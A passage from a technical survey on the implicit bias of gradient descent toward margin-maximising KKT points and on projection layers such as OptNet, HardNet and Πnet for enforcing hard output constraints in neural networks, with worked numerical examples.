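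Gradient flow on the exponential loss shows where the KKT conditions come from. If qᵢ is the margin of example i, the flow moves the weights θ in the direction Σ e^(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ, a combination of the constraint gradients with positive coefficients. If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the first has a coefficient e², or about 7, times as large. Once the weights have grown and the margins are 100 and 120, the ratio is e²⁰, or about 500 million. In the limit only the examples with the smallest margin matter, as complementary slackness requires. If the direction of the weights settles, the weights must be growing along that direction, so θ is proportional to this combination of gradients, which is the stationarity condition. Rescaling the weights so that the smallest margin is 1 makes the point feasible.

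Proving that the direction settles is harder. Lyu and Li show that a smoothed version of the normalised margin, log(1/loss)/‖θ‖ᴸ, never decreases. Let s = log‖θ‖, and let the turning speed be the rate at which the direction changes with s. The logarithm of the smoothed margin rises with s at a rate of at least L times the squared turning speed. Because the smoothed margin is bounded above, the integral of the squared speed over s is finite. The direction must therefore be hardly turning at some arbitrarily late moments, and at those moments the weights are close to a KKT point.

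This does not rule out a direction that keeps turning. A direction that turns at speed 1/s, for example, covers an infinite distance even though the integral of its squared speed is finite. Lyu and Li give a smooth homogeneous function, based on a Mexican-hat surface, on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky exclude such functions by assuming that the network is "definable", a technical condition that rules out endless oscillation. Standard layers satisfy it. Under this assumption, they prove that the direction's path has finite length.

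### Slow convergence

The gradient shrinks along with the loss, so the direction of the weights converges slowly. Suppose the two-weight network has the loss e^(−ab) and starts at (2, 1). Gradient flow keeps a² − b² at 3 while both weights grow, so the ratio b/a approaches 1, the ratio at the KKT point (1, 1). It reaches 0.86 after about 1,200 units of time and 0.93 after about 13 million.

Lyu and Li trained an image classifier on handwritten digits for 10,000 passes over the data. With a constant learning rate, its normalised margin reached about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Longer training also made their networks more robust to changes in the input.

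*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) proves a slow convergence rate for gradient descent on a ReLU network with two hidden neurons, trained on two points, −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The most robust decision threshold is 0, at a distance of 1 from both points. Gradient descent moves the threshold towards 0, but for almost every initialisation the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps. The threshold is (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the neurons' weights and b₁ and b₂ their biases. The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows like ln t.

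Whether this rate is prohibitively slow, as Smorodinsky and colleagues call it, depends on the precision required. With a constant of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the threshold is roughly 0.04 after a million steps, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 5 × 10²² steps. But at 0.04 the network already has 96% of the best possible robustness. They also argue, without proof, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster.

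### KKT points that are not optimal

The margin problem is not convex for networks with more than one layer, so a KKT point may not be a solution. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, worked out which guarantees hold for the KKT point that gradient flow reaches. The table gives their results for ReLU networks and for linear networks, which have no activation function. "None" means that for some dataset and starting weights, the point is not even a local optimum.

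| Architecture | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | Global optimum | None |
| Two layers, some connections missing | None | None |
| Two layers, some connections missing, no hidden neuron with all-zero weights | Global optimum | None |
| Two layers, no shared weights, every hidden neuron's input non-zero on every training example | Global optimum | Local optimum |
| Two layers, shared weights (convolutional), every hidden neuron's input non-zero | None | None |
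| Three or more layers, some connections missing, every hidden neuron's input non-zero | None | None |

The guarantees for two-layer linear networks without shared weights hold because the margin problem can be rewritten as a convex one. If neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ and outgoing weight vⱼ, the network's output depends only on the products uⱼ = vⱼwⱼ. For a given uⱼ, the neuron adds least to the objective when |vⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖, and the amount it adds is then ‖uⱼ‖. The margin problem therefore becomes minimising Σ‖uⱼ‖ under linear constraints, which is convex. Neurons with all-zero weights are an exception, because ‖uⱼ‖ is not differentiable at zero and the KKT conditions of the original problem do not account for this.

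One of the ReLU counterexamples has two hidden neurons and two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. Suppose one neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive outgoing weight, and the other starts inactive on both. The inactive neuron has zero gradient, so its weights stay fixed and become negligible relative to the active neuron's growing weights. The active neuron has to fit both inputs alone. After rescaling, gradient flow gives it incoming weights (0, 2) and an outgoing weight of 2, so the output is 2 × (2 × ¼) = 1 on both inputs. The squares of all the weights sum to 8.

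A small change to the weights reduces their squared length to about 7.64. The active neuron gets incoming weights (0.05, 1.8) and keeps its outgoing weight of 2. The other neuron gets incoming weights (−0.447, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0.447. On (1, ¼) the second neuron is off and the output is 2 × (0.05 + 0.45) = 1. On (−1, ¼) the first neuron contributes 0.8 and the second 0.2, so the output is also 1. The same construction works with arbitrarily small changes, so the KKT point is not a local optimum.

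The best solution gives each input its own neuron and has a squared length of about 3.9, so gradient flow ends with slightly less than half the largest possible normalised margin. The gap between the two squared lengths grows without limit as the ¼ in both inputs shrinks. At 0.01, gradient flow reaches a squared length of 200, while the best solution stays at about 4.

This failure can arise from random initial weights. If their distribution has no preferred direction, the two neurons start in this configuration about 0.6% of the time. Most of the other counterexamples assume a particular start, and Vardi and colleagues did not estimate how likely those starts are.

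### Robustness

Even a network with the largest possible normalised margin may misclassify slightly altered inputs, because the margin problem limits the length of the weights but not the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose there are 10,000 orthogonal training inputs of length R, half in each class. At one KKT point of the margin problem, the network has a separate neuron aligned with each input and outputs exactly +1 or −1 on each.

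Suppose we shift a positive training input by adding η times each negative training input and subtracting η times each positive one. Its own neuron's contribution falls from 1 to 1 − η, but each of the 5,000 negative neurons now contributes −η. The prediction flips once η exceeds about 0.0002, when the shift has a length of 0.02R. In a more robust network, each neuron outputs zero for any signal below half the strength of its own example, and flipping a prediction takes a shift of at least 0.71R.

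Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved in 2022 that when the inputs to a two-layer ReLU network are nearly at right angles to each other, every KKT point of the margin problem has this weakness to small changes in the input, even though robust networks fit the same data. Lyu and Li's argument that larger margins help robustness is still correct, because the normalised margin is a lower bound on the distance to such a network's decision boundary. In the example, however, this bound is only R/20,000.

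The result depends on the activation function and the data. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow on clustered data finds robust solutions if the network uses a polynomial version of ReLU.

### Other optimisers, finite steps and weight decay

Developers rarely train large networks with plain gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the KKT theorem to Adam and Muon, two optimisers that are standard for language models. The optimiser changes which margin problem the weights solve. Gradient descent's problem minimises the length of the weight vector, Adam's minimises the largest absolute weight, and Muon's minimises the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. For a linear classifier with one training input, (2, 1), labelled +1, gradient descent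 approaches the direction (2, 1) and Adam approaches (1, 1).

The proof requires a smooth homogeneous network, a decaying learning rate, infinitesimal steps and Adam without its usual stability constant. It also assumes that the direction of the weights converges, which Ji and Telgarsky proved for gradient flow. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) contains a similar theorem for mirror flow, a family of methods that measure changes in the weights with a chosen potential function, which also determines what the margin problem minimises.

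Lyu and Li's theorem does not cover ReLU networks trained with finite steps, but other results do for certain kinds of data. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves convergence to a particular KKT direction for a dataset of three points, given conditions on the initial weights and the step size. It also cites a 2026 analysis of high-dimensional random data, in which gradient descent ends close to the smallest weights that fit the data exactly.

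Weight decay, a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² that many developers add to the loss, stops the weights from growing forever. If training converges, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, so θ is again a positive combination of margin gradients. *ImpMIA* (2025) points out that this equation has the same form as stationarity in the margin problem and uses this to infer which examples a network was trained on. However, complementary slackness holds only approximately, because every example keeps a positive coefficient when θ is finite.

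### A convex program for two-layer networks

Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed in 2020 that if a two-layer ReLU network has enough neurons, training it with a convex loss and weight decay is equivalent to solving a convex program, so the global optimum can be found. One more neuron than there are training examples is always enough.

The idea is to sort neurons by their activation patterns. On a fixed training set, each neuron is active on some examples and inactive on the rest. Among neurons with the same pattern, the output on the training set is linear in the incoming weights, and the requirement to keep the pattern is a set of linear inequalities. The convex program is constructed as follows:

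1. List every activation pattern that some neuron could have on the training inputs.
2. For each pattern, introduce one vector u for neurons with positive outgoing weights and one for neurons with negative ones. As in the linear case, u is the product of incoming and outgoing weights.
3. Minimise the loss plus the weight-decay strength times the sum of the lengths ‖u‖, subject to the inequalities that keep each u in its pattern.

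One vector per pattern and sign is enough, because two neurons that share both can be merged without changing the output on the training set or increasing the objective.

In the counterexample with inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), gradient flow used only the pattern "active on both", for which the shortest u has length 4. The convex program also includes the patterns "active on the first only" and "active on the second only", which it uses to find the solution whose squared length is about 3.9.

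The number of patterns limits the method. If n training inputs span r dimensions, there can be up to 2[C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, r−1)] patterns, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The maximum is 4 for two inputs in two dimensions and about 5 × 10²¹ for 1,000 inputs in 10 dimensions. In practice, researchers sample patterns at random, so the result is optimal only among networks restricted to those patterns.

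In a three-layer network, the second hidden layer's activation patterns depend on the first layer's outputs, so the constraints that fix those patterns are no longer linear in the weights. Ergen and Pilanci extended the method in 2021 to some three-layer networks built from parallel subnetworks, but those need many more patterns. No comparable convex program is practical for the deep networks used today.

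Yatong Bai and co-authors adapted the method to robust training, in which the network must classify an input correctly even after an adversary changes each of its entries by up to ε. They require every activation pattern to stay the same under all such changes. Near each training input the output is then linear, with coefficient vector c, and the worst change lowers the margin by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute values of c's entries. If c = (3, −1) and ε = 0.1, the margin falls by 0.4. Both this worst-case margin and the pattern requirement can be expressed in a convex program. The result bounds the worst-case loss on the training examples, but the requirement may exclude the most robust network, and the bound does not cover new inputs.

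### Very wide networks

Convex theory also applies approximately to very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, because these networks are nearly linear in their weights, and a convex loss of a linear model is convex in the weights. Suppose a two-layer network outputs the signed sum of its m hidden neurons divided by √m, and training moves its weight vector a total distance D. If the movement is spread evenly, each neuron's weights move by about D/√m. The output is linear in these weights except when a neuron switches on or off for some input, and such small movements switch only a small fraction of the neurons. The total deviation from a linear model is of order D²/√m, which vanishes as m grows.

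Another argument replaces convexity with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, introduced in the first section. Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors on n examples. Let e be the vector of errors and J the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the n outputs with respect to the weights. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀe, and its squared length is eᵀJJᵀe. If μ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, this squared length is at least μ‖e‖², which equals 2μ times the loss. When the lowest possible loss is zero, this bound is the PL inequality. For μ to be positive, the network needs at least as many weights as examples.

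The PL inequality has to hold wherever training goes. When it does, gradient flow travels at most √(2 × initial loss/μ), so the inequality only needs to hold within that distance of the starting point. In the two-weight network, μ is a² + b². A run from (3, 0) starts with a loss of ½. Within 0.4 of that point, μ is at least 2.6² = 6.76, so the flow travels at most 0.39, stays in this region and reaches a global minimum. From (0.1, 0), μ starts at only 0.01, and the argument fails. Wide networks resemble the first case because, as the width grows, μ stays roughly the same while individual weights need to move less.

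The argument does not extend directly to the exponential loss. In a linear model, the squared gradient of that loss shrinks like the square of the loss, so no fixed μ works. This is why training on squared error can converge at a geometric rate, while the direction of the weights in the margin problem converges so slowly.

### A fairness constraint on a wide network

Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, used the linear approximation to prove a guarantee for constrained training. One of their examples is equal recall on the COMPAS data, which requires the classifier to identify the same share of actual reoffenders among black defendants as among white ones. This constraint is not convex even over functions. As in the proxy method of Cotter and co-authors, only the weight updates use a convex substitute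 for the error rates. After each step, the algorithm projects the weights onto a ball of radius D around their starting values and caps the multipliers at κ.

After T steps with m hidden neurons, the constraint violation is at most a constant times

D^(3/2)/√T + D²/κ + D^(5/2)/m^(1/4),

and the excess loss is at most a constant times κD^(3/2)/√T + κD^(5/2)/m^(1/4). Unlike the theorem of Elenter and colleagues, this result does not assume that each round of training finds a near-global minimum. It covers only a randomised classifier that draws from the T networks.

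The required width is far beyond anything practical. Chen and colleagues ran their experiment with D = 10, κ = 1 and 201 hidden neurons. If the unknown constants are 1, the width term in the violation bound is 84 and the D²/κ term is 100, although two recall rates can differ by at most 1. Reducing D²/κ to 0.01 takes κ = 10,000, and reducing the width term in the excess loss to 0.01 then takes 10³⁴ neurons. A smaller D does not solve the problem, because it lowers the probability that the theorem holds.

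The convex substitutes cause another difficulty. The theorem compares the trained classifier with the best network that satisfies the substitute constraints, but no network satisfies them for equal recall. Let t be the label times the output. The substitutes are max(0, 1 − t) for an error and max(−1, t) for its negative, and their sum is at least 1 for every t. Equal recall consists of two constraints, that neither group's error rate exceeds the other's. The left-hand sides of their substitute versions add up to at least 2, so they cannot both be at most 0, as the constraints require. The bound on excess loss therefore has no network to use as its benchmark. The bound on the violation is also doubtful, since the usual proof of such a bound starts from a network that satisfies the substitute constraints.

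The experiment itself supports the use of a randomised classifier. The table gives the results on test data, in per cent.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Recall, black defendants | Recall, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 65.6 | 50.0 | 28.9 |
| Random draw from all saved networks | 63.4 | 46.3 | 41.0 |
| Random draw from two networks | 66.0 | 48.8 | 41.4 |
| Network with the lowest loss | 66.7 | 55.3 | 40.2 |
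| Last iterate | 67.2 | 66.1 | 36.8 |

Both randomised predictors reduced the recall gap from 21 points without constraints to between 5 and 7, but the last iterate had a gap of 29 points. Chen and colleagues also saw recall oscillate during training, which they attribute to the two constraints being violated in turn. These are single figures without error bars, from about 1,850 test defendants, but they are much less favourable to the last iterate than the COMPAS result of Elenter and colleagues, whose constraint was convex over functions.

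## Projecting outputs onto a convex set

With most of the methods described so far, the final network may still violate its constraint. A projection layer at the end of the network avoids this if the constraint is pointwise and the permitted outputs form a known convex set. The earlier layers produce a proposal u, and the projection layer returns P(u), the point in the permitted set nearest to u.

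The projection P(u) lies in the set for every u, so the output is feasible whatever the weights are. This guarantee does not depend on the loss or the optimiser, so it holds even when training is non-convex or diverges. It also holds before training starts and on inputs unlike any in the training data. The set can vary with the input, for example when a power grid's generators have to match the current demand.

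Suppose the constraint is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 and the network proposes (1.2, 0.6). The sum is 0.8 too high. The shortest way back to the limit is to lower both entries equally, by 0.4 each, so the layer returns (0.8, 0.2). For a single constraint a·y ≤ b, Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give the general formula

P(u) = u − a · max(0, a·u − b)/‖a‖².

Here a = (1, 1) and b = 1. A proposal that already satisfies the constraint does not move.

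With several constraints there is usually no such formula, because correcting one violation can cause another. If y₂ must also be at least 0.3, then (0.8, 0.2) is no longer feasible, and raising y₂ to 0.3 pushes the sum above 1 again. The nearest feasible point is (0.7, 0.3), and finding it requires considering both constraints at once.

### OptNet

Minimising the squared distance to u under linear constraints is a quadratic program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle well. In 2017 Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter introduced OptNet, which uses a quadratic program as a layer of a network. A solver computes the layer's output. Training also requires the derivative of that output with respect to u, which OptNet computes by differentiating the program's KKT conditions.

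In the example, stationarity is y − u + λ(1, 1) = 0, with λ = 0.4. Since the multiplier is positive, complementary slackness keeps y₁ + y₂ at 1 after any small change. If the proposal changes by du, the output and multiplier therefore change by dy and dλ such that

dy − du + dλ(1, 1) = 0 and dy₁ + dy₂ = 0.

The solution is dy₁ = (du₁ − du₂)/2 and dy₂ = −dy₁. With more variables and constraints, the same step gives a larger system of linear equations.

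These KKT conditions identify the nearest point because they apply to the small convex problem inside the layer, not to the training of the weights.

### HardNet

HardNet replaces the solver with a formula for several linear constraints. Suppose the constraints require each value aᵢ·y to lie between a lower and an upper limit. HardNet clips every value that is out of range to the nearest limit and leaves the other values unchanged. If A is the matrix with rows aᵢ, the layer returns

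u + A⁺[max(0, lower − Au) − max(0, Au − upper)],

where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse, which converts the desired changes in Au into a change in u.

The rows of A must be linearly independent, so A cannot have more rows than there are outputs. This excludes the triangle y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0, y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, which needs three rows for two outputs.

HardNet's output is feasible but may not be the nearest feasible point. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + 0.1y₂ ≤ 3, and the proposal is (2, 0). The nearest feasible point is (1, 0). HardNet lowers y₁ to 1 but keeps y₁ + 0.1y₂ at 2, so it raises y₂ to 10. Such large corrections arise when two constraints are nearly parallel.

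Min and Azizan tested the layer on non-convex optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. The network had no measurable constraint violations, and its average objective was −14.10, compared with −14.28 for a conventional solver that took about 180 times as long.

### Πnet

Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, return to the nearest point but compute it with a faster, specialised method. They introduce an extra variable w = Cy that holds the values of all the inequality expressions, and then work with two simple sets. The first contains every pair (y, w) that satisfies the equalities and w = Cy. The second contains every pair in which w is within its limits. Projecting onto either set is easy, and the Douglas–Rachford algorithm combines the two projections. Starting from a point s, each pass does the following:

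1. Project s onto the first set to get z.
2. Compute 2z − s, move its y part towards the proposal, and clip its w part to the limits. Call the result t.
3. Add a multiple of t − z to s.

The y part of z converges to the projection. To compute the gradient, Πnet differentiates the condition that, at convergence, another pass leaves s unchanged. This gives a linear system, which a second iterative solver solves approximately, so training does not need to store every pass.

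The main benchmarks have 100 variables with 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, or 1,000 variables with 500 of each. Each size has a convex quadratic objective and a non-convex one with an added sine term. The input sets the right-hand side of the equalities, and the inequalities are the same for every input. The networks learn by minimising the objective directly, without examples of correct solutions.

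On the small non-convex problems, a network trained for four seconds had an average optimality gap of 0.35% and an average constraint violation that rounds to zero at five decimal places. The gap is measured against the answer from IPOPT, a conventional solver that may find only a local optimum. Grontas and colleagues count a problem as solved if the answer's largest violation is at most 0.001 and its gap is at most 5%. Πnet solved the vast majority of both the small and the large non-convex test problems. DC3, a 2021 method that reduces inequality violations with gradient steps, was up to eleven times as fast, but its violations and gaps on the large problems were too big for practical use.

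The table gives median run times for one problem and for a batch of 1,024. The general-purpose layer is an OptNet-style differentiable quadratic-program solver.

| Objective and variables | Πnet | General-purpose layer | Conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex, 100 | 5.6 ms / 13 ms | 13 ms / 137 ms | 33 ms / 42 s |
| Non-convex, 1,000 | 6.3 ms / 280 ms | 58 ms / 19 s | 10 s / 3 hours |
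| Convex, 100 | 5.5 ms / 13 ms | 14 ms / 160 ms | 0.6 ms / 0.6 s |
| Convex, 1,000 | 6.3 ms / 280 ms | 63 ms / 22 s | 60 ms / 62 s |

Πnet's advantage is greatest on large batches, which a graphics processor can handle in parallel. For a single small convex problem, the conventional solver was nine times faster than Πnet and gave the reference solution.

### Stopping the solver early

The feasibility argument requires an exact projection, but an iterative solver stops after finitely many passes. Πnet's output may therefore violate the inequalities, though it still satisfies the equalities because z always lies in the first set.

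In the example with y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, suppose the algorithm starts from the proposal (1.2, 0.6), with a step multiple of 1 and an equal pull towards the proposal and towards 2z − s. The first pass returns the proposal itself, which violates the constraint by 0.8. Each further pass divides the violation by three, giving 0.27, 0.09 and so on. The violation falls below 0.001 on the eighth pass but never reaches exactly zero.

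A small violation is often acceptable, but the number of passes needed varies between inputs. In *Convex-SKM-Net*, Zhu, Zhang and Hou (2026) tested Πnet on quadrotor control problems that include limits on the lengths of vectors. 400 passes was the lowest setting they tried at which all 3,000 test outputs had violations of at most 0.001. The average optimality gap was already small at well under 400 passes, so a small average gap is not evidence that every output is feasible.

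Zhu and colleagues also used Πnet to correct a network's predictions for convex versions of power-grid problems. Πnet met the tolerance on 98.5% of tests for a grid with 118 nodes and 99.2% for one with 300. On the larger grid it took 21 seconds per problem, while a conventional solver took 0.4 seconds and met the tolerance every time. An independent comparison would be useful, because Zhu and colleagues were proposing their own rival layer, which met the tolerance on all these tests and was much faster than Πnet. Their layer is also iterative and has the same limitation in principle.

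Developers can check each output's violation at run time and run more iterations if the violation is too large. They can also tighten the inequalities slightly. If the solver is given y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.999 and its violation is at most 0.001, the output satisfies the original limit of 1 exactly. Tightening does not work for an inequality that every feasible point satisfies with equality.

Other layers avoid the problem. HardNet has no iterations to cut short, so its outputs are feasible up to rounding error. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) construct an iterative layer for ellipsoids whose output is feasible at any depth. The layer starts at the ellipsoid's centre and takes gradient steps towards the proposal, with a penalty that grows near the boundary to keep the steps inside. They prove that no step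 leaves the ellipsoid if the penalty is strong enough and the steps are short enough. Stopping early affects only how close the output is to the feasible point nearest the proposal.

Their bound on that distance can shrink slowly. For a disc of radius 1 and a proposal at distance 3 from its centre, halving the bound eventually takes 16 times as many steps. The bound is pessimistic here, because with the smallest permitted penalty and the longest permitted step, the first step reaches the nearest point.

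### Lost gradients

A projection layer can make a network harder to train. In the example, raising both entries of the proposal (1.2, 0.6) by the same amount leaves the output at (0.8, 0.2). The layer therefore removes the component along (1, 1) from the gradient it passes back to earlier layers.

Suppose the correct output is (0.5, −0.1), which is feasible, and the loss is half the squared distance to it. The gradient at (0.8, 0.2) is (0.3, 0.3), which lies entirely along (1, 1), so this example contributes no gradient to the network's weights. The loss is still 0.09, and moving the output into the interior, to (0.5, −0.1), would reduce it to zero.

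This point fails the KKT conditions because stationarity requires a multiplier of −0.3, while dual feasibility requires a nonnegative one. If the correct output were (1.1, 0.5), outside the permitted set, the layer would still remove the whole gradient, but the multiplier would be +0.3 and (0.8, 0.2) would be the best feasible answer. The lost gradient is therefore harmful only when the output should move away from the boundary.

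At a corner of the set, the layer can remove every component of the gradient. If both outputs must lie between 0 and 1, a proposal of (2, 3) becomes (1, 1), and no small change in the proposal affects the result. Training may still continue because the examples share weights, so a step that helps another example may bring this proposal back into range.

Findeisen and colleagues supply the missing signal with a second loss term, 0.1 times the squared distance between the proposal and the correct output. In the example, this adds a gradient of (0.14, 0.14), which moves the proposal back towards the permitted set. This term requires a known correct output, which is not available when a network learns by minimising an objective function directly.

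Adding the layer only after training also preserves the gradient, but the network then cannot learn to adjust for the correction. Grontas and colleagues compared the two approaches on the small non-convex problems, with about eight seconds of training for each. The average gap was 0.2% with the layer in training and 2.2% when they trained with a penalty and added the layer afterwards. More training did not reduce the 2.2% gap. Lost gradients were therefore not a serious obstacle in this test.

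The paper also gives a one-dimensional example in which the output must be at most x. The unconstrained optimum is x + 2, which projects to x, but the best feasible output is x − 2. Projecting an unconstrained solution can therefore give a poor answer. Training with the layer can also fail here, because if the proposal starts above x, the output stays at x and the gradient is zero.

Findeisen and colleagues had mixed results with a drone that learned to fly through simulated mazes. With 10,000 training examples, the drone reached the goal in 102 of 108 test flights when the layer was part of training and in 60 when they added it after training. With the full dataset of about 83,000 examples, adding the layer after training was slightly better, with 102 successful flights against 96.

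### Soft-radial projection

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, propose a layer that never maps two proposals to the same output. It uses a fixed anchor point strictly inside the permitted set:

1. Draw a line from the anchor to the proposal. If the proposal is outside the set, replace it with the point where the line crosses the boundary.
2. Move the result towards the anchor, multiplying its distance from the anchor by a factor r that is below 1 and rises towards 1 for more distant proposals.

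The line from the anchor at the origin to the proposal (1.2, 0.6) crosses the boundary at (0.67, 0.33). One of their formulas for the factor is r = ε + (1 − ε)ρ/(ρ + λ), where ρ is the squared distance from the anchor to the proposal. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, r is 0.91 and the output is (0.61, 0.30). Doubling the proposal raises the output's sum from 0.91 to 0.98, whereas a hard radial layer, which omits the second step, would give a sum of 1 both times.

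Schneider and Kuhn prove that the layer's matrix of derivatives is invertible wherever it exists, which is almost everywhere. At such points, the loss has zero gradient with respect to the proposal only if it has zero gradient with respect to the output. If the loss is convex, an output with zero gradient minimises it over the permitted set.

The gradient can still become very small. In the example, making the proposal ten times as large makes the sum of the outputs about 800 times less sensitive to scaling. The layer also reaches the boundary only in the limit. If the best output is on the boundary, as it always is for a non-constant linear cost, the proposals have to grow without bound to approach it.

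The layer also moves proposals that are already feasible. With the same settings, it maps (0.3, 0.3) to about (0.16, 0.16). It therefore has to be part of training and is unsuitable for correcting an existing network.

In one experiment, networks divided money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each. Over five runs, the Sharpe ratio after trading costs (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) averaged 0.70 with the soft-radial layer, 0.60 with a hard radial layer called RAYEN and 0.44 with nearest-point projection. In a second experiment, networks allocated ride-sharing vehicles to 150 zones. Networks using nearest-point projection served 72% of demand, while those using the soft-radial layer, RAYEN, DC3 or an adapted HardNet each served 84%.

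These results are evidence against nearest-point projection on these tasks, but weaker evidence that avoiding lost gradients explains the difference. RAYEN also maps many proposals to one output, yet it matched the soft-radial layer on ride-sharing. In the portfolio test, the soft-radial layer may have done better because it pulls every portfolio towards the anchor. When the caps are equal, the anchor that Schneider and Kuhn recommend for such sets is an equal split among the assets. The soft-radial layer's low turnover (0.04, compared with 0.11 for RAYEN) fits this explanation.

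### Expressive power

A layer that alters the network's outputs might prevent it from representing the function that a task requires. For nearest-point projection this cannot happen if the required function f is feasible. Projection leaves f(x) where it is and never increases distances, so for any network output g(x),

‖P(g(x)) − f(x)‖ = ‖P(g(x)) − P(f(x))‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − f(x)‖.

The layer therefore does not increase the error at any input, and the parametrisation gap for feasible functions is no larger than without the layer.

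HardNet can increase the error because it does not move the output to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. Min and Azizan bound this increase. Since f(x) satisfies the constraints, the network can violate each one by at most the change in aᵢ·y between f(x) and g(x). The error after the correction is therefore at most 1 + ‖A⁺‖‖A‖ times the error before it, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. For the nearly parallel constraints above, this bound is about 21 times the original error. If the correct output is (1, 0) and the network proposes (2, 0), the error grows from 1 to 10.

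If A varies continuously with the input and the inputs come from a closed and bounded set, the same factor works for every input. A large enough network can make its own error as small as desired, so a network with the HardNet layer can approximate any feasible function that ordinary networks can approximate. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist but does not guarantee that training will find them.

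A correct constraint can also improve predictions where there are no data. Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2, with known limits on the function across the whole test range. The mean squared error was 0.16 with HardNet and 1.85 for a plain network. A network trained with a fixed penalty for violating the limits had an error of 2.36, because the penalty applied only at the training points.

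### Conditions outside the guarantee

The developer has to know the permitted set for every input. If the set comes from training, as with the polytope of safe activations in the section on language models, the layer guarantees only that the output lies in the learned set.

The set must also contain at least one point. Grontas and colleagues generated only benchmark problems that had feasible solutions, but in practice a power grid may face more demand than it can supply. HardNet's formula still returns an output in such a case, without an error. For example, if the outputs must sum to at least 2 and at most 1, and the proposed outputs sum to 1.5, the two corrections cancel and the layer returns the proposal unchanged.

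Some important requirements are not convex. Πnet can plan routes for several vehicles within limits on speed and acceleration, but its constraints do not prevent collisions, because the set of collision-free routes is not convex. The next section covers non-convex output constraints.

A feasible output may still be useless. Before training, the drone hit a wall on every flight without the projection layer. With the layer, it never hit a wall but never reached the goal either. Projection also does not make training converge to a good network. Schneider and Kuhn prove that, with their layer, the PL inequality fails over the whole space of proposals even when the problem is just to minimise the squared length of a vector in a ball.

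Finally, the constraint applies only to the network's output, not to what happens afterwards. The drone's layer keeps each acceleration command within a set that is safe according to a model of the drone's motion. When Findeisen and colleagues simulated gusts of wind, some flights left the safe region even though every command was feasible.

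## Nonlinear constraints in engineering models

Many engineering constraints are not convex. A network's output may then have several nearest feasible points, and a solver may fail to find any feasible point. In a chemical plant, for example, the amount of a substance in a stream is the stream's flow rate times the substance's concentration. If a network predicts both and their product must equal 4, (1, 4) and (4, 1) are feasible, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), is not, because its product is 6.25. The equations of a power grid contain similar products of voltages.

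Plant operators, grid operators and controllers repeatedly solve the same kind of optimisation problem with different inputs. A trained network can do this much faster than a conventional solver, but an answer that violates physical laws or safety limits is of little use.

### KKT conditions in the loss

One approach is to add the problem's KKT conditions to the loss. The network predicts the multipliers along with the solution, and the loss penalises how far the prediction is from meeting each condition. Rahul Nellikkath and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis did this in 2021 for DC optimal power flow, the problem of meeting electricity demand as cheaply as possible under a linear approximation of the grid's physics. This problem is convex, so a prediction with zero KKT error is optimal. But training usually leaves some error, and the prediction can then be infeasible, as with any other fixed penalty.

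If the problem is not convex, a KKT penalty can be zero at bad points as well as good ones. In the first section's example of minimising −x² between 0 and 2 subject to x ≤ 1, the KKT error is zero at the solution, x = 1, and also at x = 0, the worst feasible point.

### KKT equations inside a layer

In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025) apply the KKT conditions to a different problem, that of finding the feasible point nearest to a network's initial output. The final layer of their network, KKT-HardNet, solves the KKT conditions of this problem as a system of equations.

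Inequalities need some preparation. A slack variable s ≥ 0 turns g(y) ≤ 0 into the equation g(y) + s = 0. The conditions that remain are λ ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and λs = 0, and a single equation can replace all three:

λ + s = √(λ² + s²).

Squaring both sides gives λs = 0, so λ or s is zero, and the square root makes the other non-negative. The system now has as many equations as unknowns. The layer solves it with Newton's method, which repeatedly solves linear approximations of the equations.

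Feasibility is one of the KKT conditions, so any exact solution of them is feasible, whether or not the constraints are convex. Iftakher and colleagues acknowledge that this solution may not be the feasible point nearest to the proposal. If the output must lie on the circle y₁² + y₂² = 1 and the proposal is (1.5, 0), both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) satisfy the KKT conditions, although (−1, 0) is the farthest point on the circle.

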